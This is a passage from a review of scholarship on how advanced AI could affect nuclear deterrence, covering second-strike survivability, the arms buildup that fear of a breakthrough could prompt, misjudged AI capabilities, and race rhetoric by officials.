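Nuclear deterrence may weaken Tan's first assumption. If a state that comes second in AI still has a secure second strike, the winner cannot simply dictate to it, so coming second is less frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination. Governments that keep their nuclear forces secure may therefore have less reason to rush AI development.

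### Fear before the breakthrough

Governments may react to the possibility of a breakthrough long before they know whether it will happen. If a state needs ten years to build new silos and submarines, and fears that AI could expose its current ones in 2036, it has to start building in 2026. By the time it learns whether the fear was justified, it will have built the weapons and its rivals will have responded to them.

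Pimpale expects this fear to encourage states to build larger arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, and attack rivals' satellites and chip industries. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are much more confident that second-strike forces will survive, but they worry that states will protect them in dangerous ways, such as driving launchers faster, which causes more accidents, or delegating launch authority in advance. Both sides therefore see danger in preparing for a disarming strike, even though they disagree about whether one will become possible.

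Rendall and colleagues warn that AI capability is so hard to measure that two governments could look at the same technology and each expect to win a war.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests when such errors are most likely. He writes about particular military uses of AI and expressly excludes AGI. In his account, people first expect too much of a new technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn what it can do. He considers the first period the most dangerous, because a military may rely on software that is not ready. The second has risks too, since officers might ignore a program that correctly identifies a false alarm. The same pattern could affect how governments see their rivals' AI. A state that believes a rival's exaggerated claims may put its missiles on alert against a system that does not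 work.

American officials have given rivals reason to worry. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but its leaders could conclude from such statements that they must. Lalwani advises officials to be careful when talking about being first to a wonder weapon. She also wants governments to bring AI and nuclear experts together, because AI experts often know little about submarines and launch procedures, and nuclear planners may not know what the newest models can do.
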